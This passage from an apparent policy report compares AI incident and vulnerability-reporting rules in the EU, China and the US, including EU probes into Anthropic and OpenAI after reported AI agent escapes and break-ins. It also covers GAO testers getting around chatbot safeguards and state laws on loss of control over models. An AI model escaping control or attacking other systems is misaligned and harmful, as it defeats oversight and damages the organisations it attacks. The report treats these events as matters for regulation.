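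Both companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the testing exemption by treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

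So far the Act has led to incomplete reports and a slow investigation, but no fine. It also lets officials ask follow-up questions, with fines for misleading answers. The Act allows EU regulators to share incident information with foreign counterparts, so American officials could learn from them about a break-in at an American company.

### Europe's 24-hour clock for exploited flaws

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers flaws in ordinary products. Since September 11, 2026, anyone who makes connected hardware or software for the EU market has had to report product flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty applies wherever the maker is based and includes products already on sale, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

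Suppose a router company learns at 9 am on Monday, March 1, 2027 that criminals are using a flaw in its routers. It must send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday and a fuller notification, with a first assessment, by 9 am on Thursday. If it releases a patch on March 10, its final report is due by March 24, fourteen days after the patch. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The company must also tell affected users.

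A company files each report once, on a platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened on the day the duty began. The platform sends the report to ENISA and to one country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. A company established in the EU reports to the team in the country where it mainly makes its security decisions. That may be the country of an engineering site rather than the head office. According to Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026), choosing the wrong country may invalidate the report.

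Most of the flaws that AI models find fall outside this duty. Neither the bank's compression flaw nor any of nearly 38,000 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard would qualify unless the software's maker learned that attackers were using it. The law is meant for flaws like the Ivanti ones that intruders exploited in October.

An AI model can be part of a product covered by the EU Cyber Resilience Act. Software that runs remotely and that people only visit, such as a website, isn't necessarily covered, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s Reporting Started Last Friday, September 11* (2026). A downloaded app is covered, along with any remote processing by its maker that it needs to work. The law could therefore cover the model behind a chatbot's phone app, but might not cover the same chatbot in a browser.

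National market surveillance authorities enforce the duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The law allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but most of it, apparently including the article on fines, doesn't apply until December 11, 2027. A company that misses a deadline before then may face little more than an order to comply. The reports go to officials and users, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the first months have gone.

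### China's two-day rule

China requires companies to report far more flaws. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. Companies that provide network products in China, including software, must report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, even if nobody has exploited it and no patch exists. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is ready and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

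An early case showed how broadly officials understood the duty. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source tool used inside a vast number of other programs. Following normal practice for coordinated disclosure, the engineer told the tool's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation in the United States. Chinese media reported that the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw too.

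There is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence has access to the vulnerability reports, and weaker evidence that it uses them. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the vulnerability reports with the national emergency response team, whose partners include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft found that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and judged that this "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rules.

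Both arguments are circumstantial. Chinese hacking groups were becoming more skilled anyway, and defenders were getting better at spotting zero-days. But an intelligence agency has an obvious use for details of unpatched flaws, so it probably benefits from receiving them, though outsiders can't measure how much. Gold Eagle raises a similar worry. A statute would protect CISA's exemption for reported flaws better than agency rules, which officials can rewrite.

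### Bills in Congress

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would create a federal mandate. The bill's main duties would apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

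These companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Before each release, they would disclose which risks they had assessed and what they found. Private auditors with full access to records, staff and systems would check every six months whether the companies were following their plans. Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk.

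CAISI would license the auditors and receive the incident reports. The draft would also make the centre permanent in law and authorise $100 million a year for it through 2029, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But the testing and auditing duties would fall on developers and private firms, and government evaluation of unreleased models would still depend largely on agreements. Auditors would check each company against its own plan, so a company could pass with a weak one.

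The sponsors later split up the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The sponsors put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the main changes. The FRONTIER Act cuts the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and creates a public register of large frontier developers. It sets four triggers for an incident report, three of which don't require harm. It also requires Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they check.

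*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a floor vote in December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. The most disputed provision would block for three years any state laws on how companies build AI models. De Mooy notes that a shorter proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. The House's annual defence bill would extend the 2015 Sharing Act for ten years. The extension would protect companies that report voluntarily, but would not require any company to report.

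Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants Congress to "quickly take up and pass legislation to address AI safety threats". She plans an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure. In her statement of November 18, she doesn't specify whether the legislation should require testing before release.

Hassan was responding to covert tests she had asked the GAO to carry out, MeriTalk reports. GAO investigators got around the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and obtained information usable in an attack from each in less than 12 hours of testing. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the products. The investigators needed no mandate or agreement, because anyone can test a product that is already public. Only testing before release requires the developer's cooperation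 or a law.

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. LawAI points out that theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that escapes and attacks another company would often not count. The governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. The federal proposal would replace the frontier safety laws in all three states with national rules, according to Trahan's office.

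### Whether binding rules slow releases

The AI Act has no waiting period or approval step. Developers must finish their tests and paperwork before launch, but companies that already test carefully lose little time. Incident reports don't delay a launch because they are filed after something has gone wrong, and the audits in the American draft take place every six months rather than before each model's release.

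The two best-documented delays of American frontier models in 2026 were GPT-5.6's 13-day preview, which followed a government request, and Fable 5's 18-day shutdown, which came from export controls. Neither came from a testing statute. Export controls are binding law, but such an open-ended power is harder for a company to plan for than a fixed list of duties.

Binding rules can delay a launch when a developer has to satisfy a regulator first. Google opened its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't open it in the EU until two months later, after the Irish data protection regulator complained that it hadn't received enough information about privacy. The AI Act could have a similar effect if developers begin to wait for informal reassurance from Brussels, but it has been enforced for only four months, which is too short to tell. Making the American 30-day review compulsory would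 also delay some launches, by up to 30 days if the developer couldn't overlap it with other work.

### Whether a central store is a danger

In October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter that the Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws. For example, if companies reported 500 flaws each month and the average flaw took two months to repair, the list would hold about 1,000 flaws at any time. If they reported only the 2% that attackers were already using, it would hold about 20.

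The European store should therefore be much smaller than one that takes every flaw, and a thief would find only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. A theft would still do harm by spreading them to more attackers, and the law creates more copies by requiring reports to go to several countries. To limit this, the first national team to receive a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

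China's store and Gold Eagle both hold the more valuable kind of flaw, those that attackers may not know about. Reporting to the American system is voluntary, but a stolen report would be just as useful to an attacker. The objection is strongest against a store that accepts unexploited flaws with working demonstrations, whether or not the law requires reporting. Officials could reduce the danger by deleting the demonstration once they have confirmed a flaw and keeping only what they need to track the repair.

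### The duties compared

The two American bills share a row because the FRONTIER Act grew out of the earlier draft.

| Instrument | Who must act | What they test or report | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies; developers may take part | Hacking skill of covered frontier models | Government testers | Up to 30 days' access before other partners | None for developers |
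| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Their own model tests; serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Incidents "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; possible recall |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products for the EU market | Exploited flaws; severe incidents | A national response team and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, probably from December 2027 |
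| China's 2021 rules | Providers of network products in China | All flaws in their products | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | 2 days | Correction orders and fines |
| Great American AI Act (draft) and FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Risk plans, outside audits and safety incidents | The public, private auditors and, in the draft, CAISI | Incidents within 15 days in the draft, 72 hours in the bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the draft |
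| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
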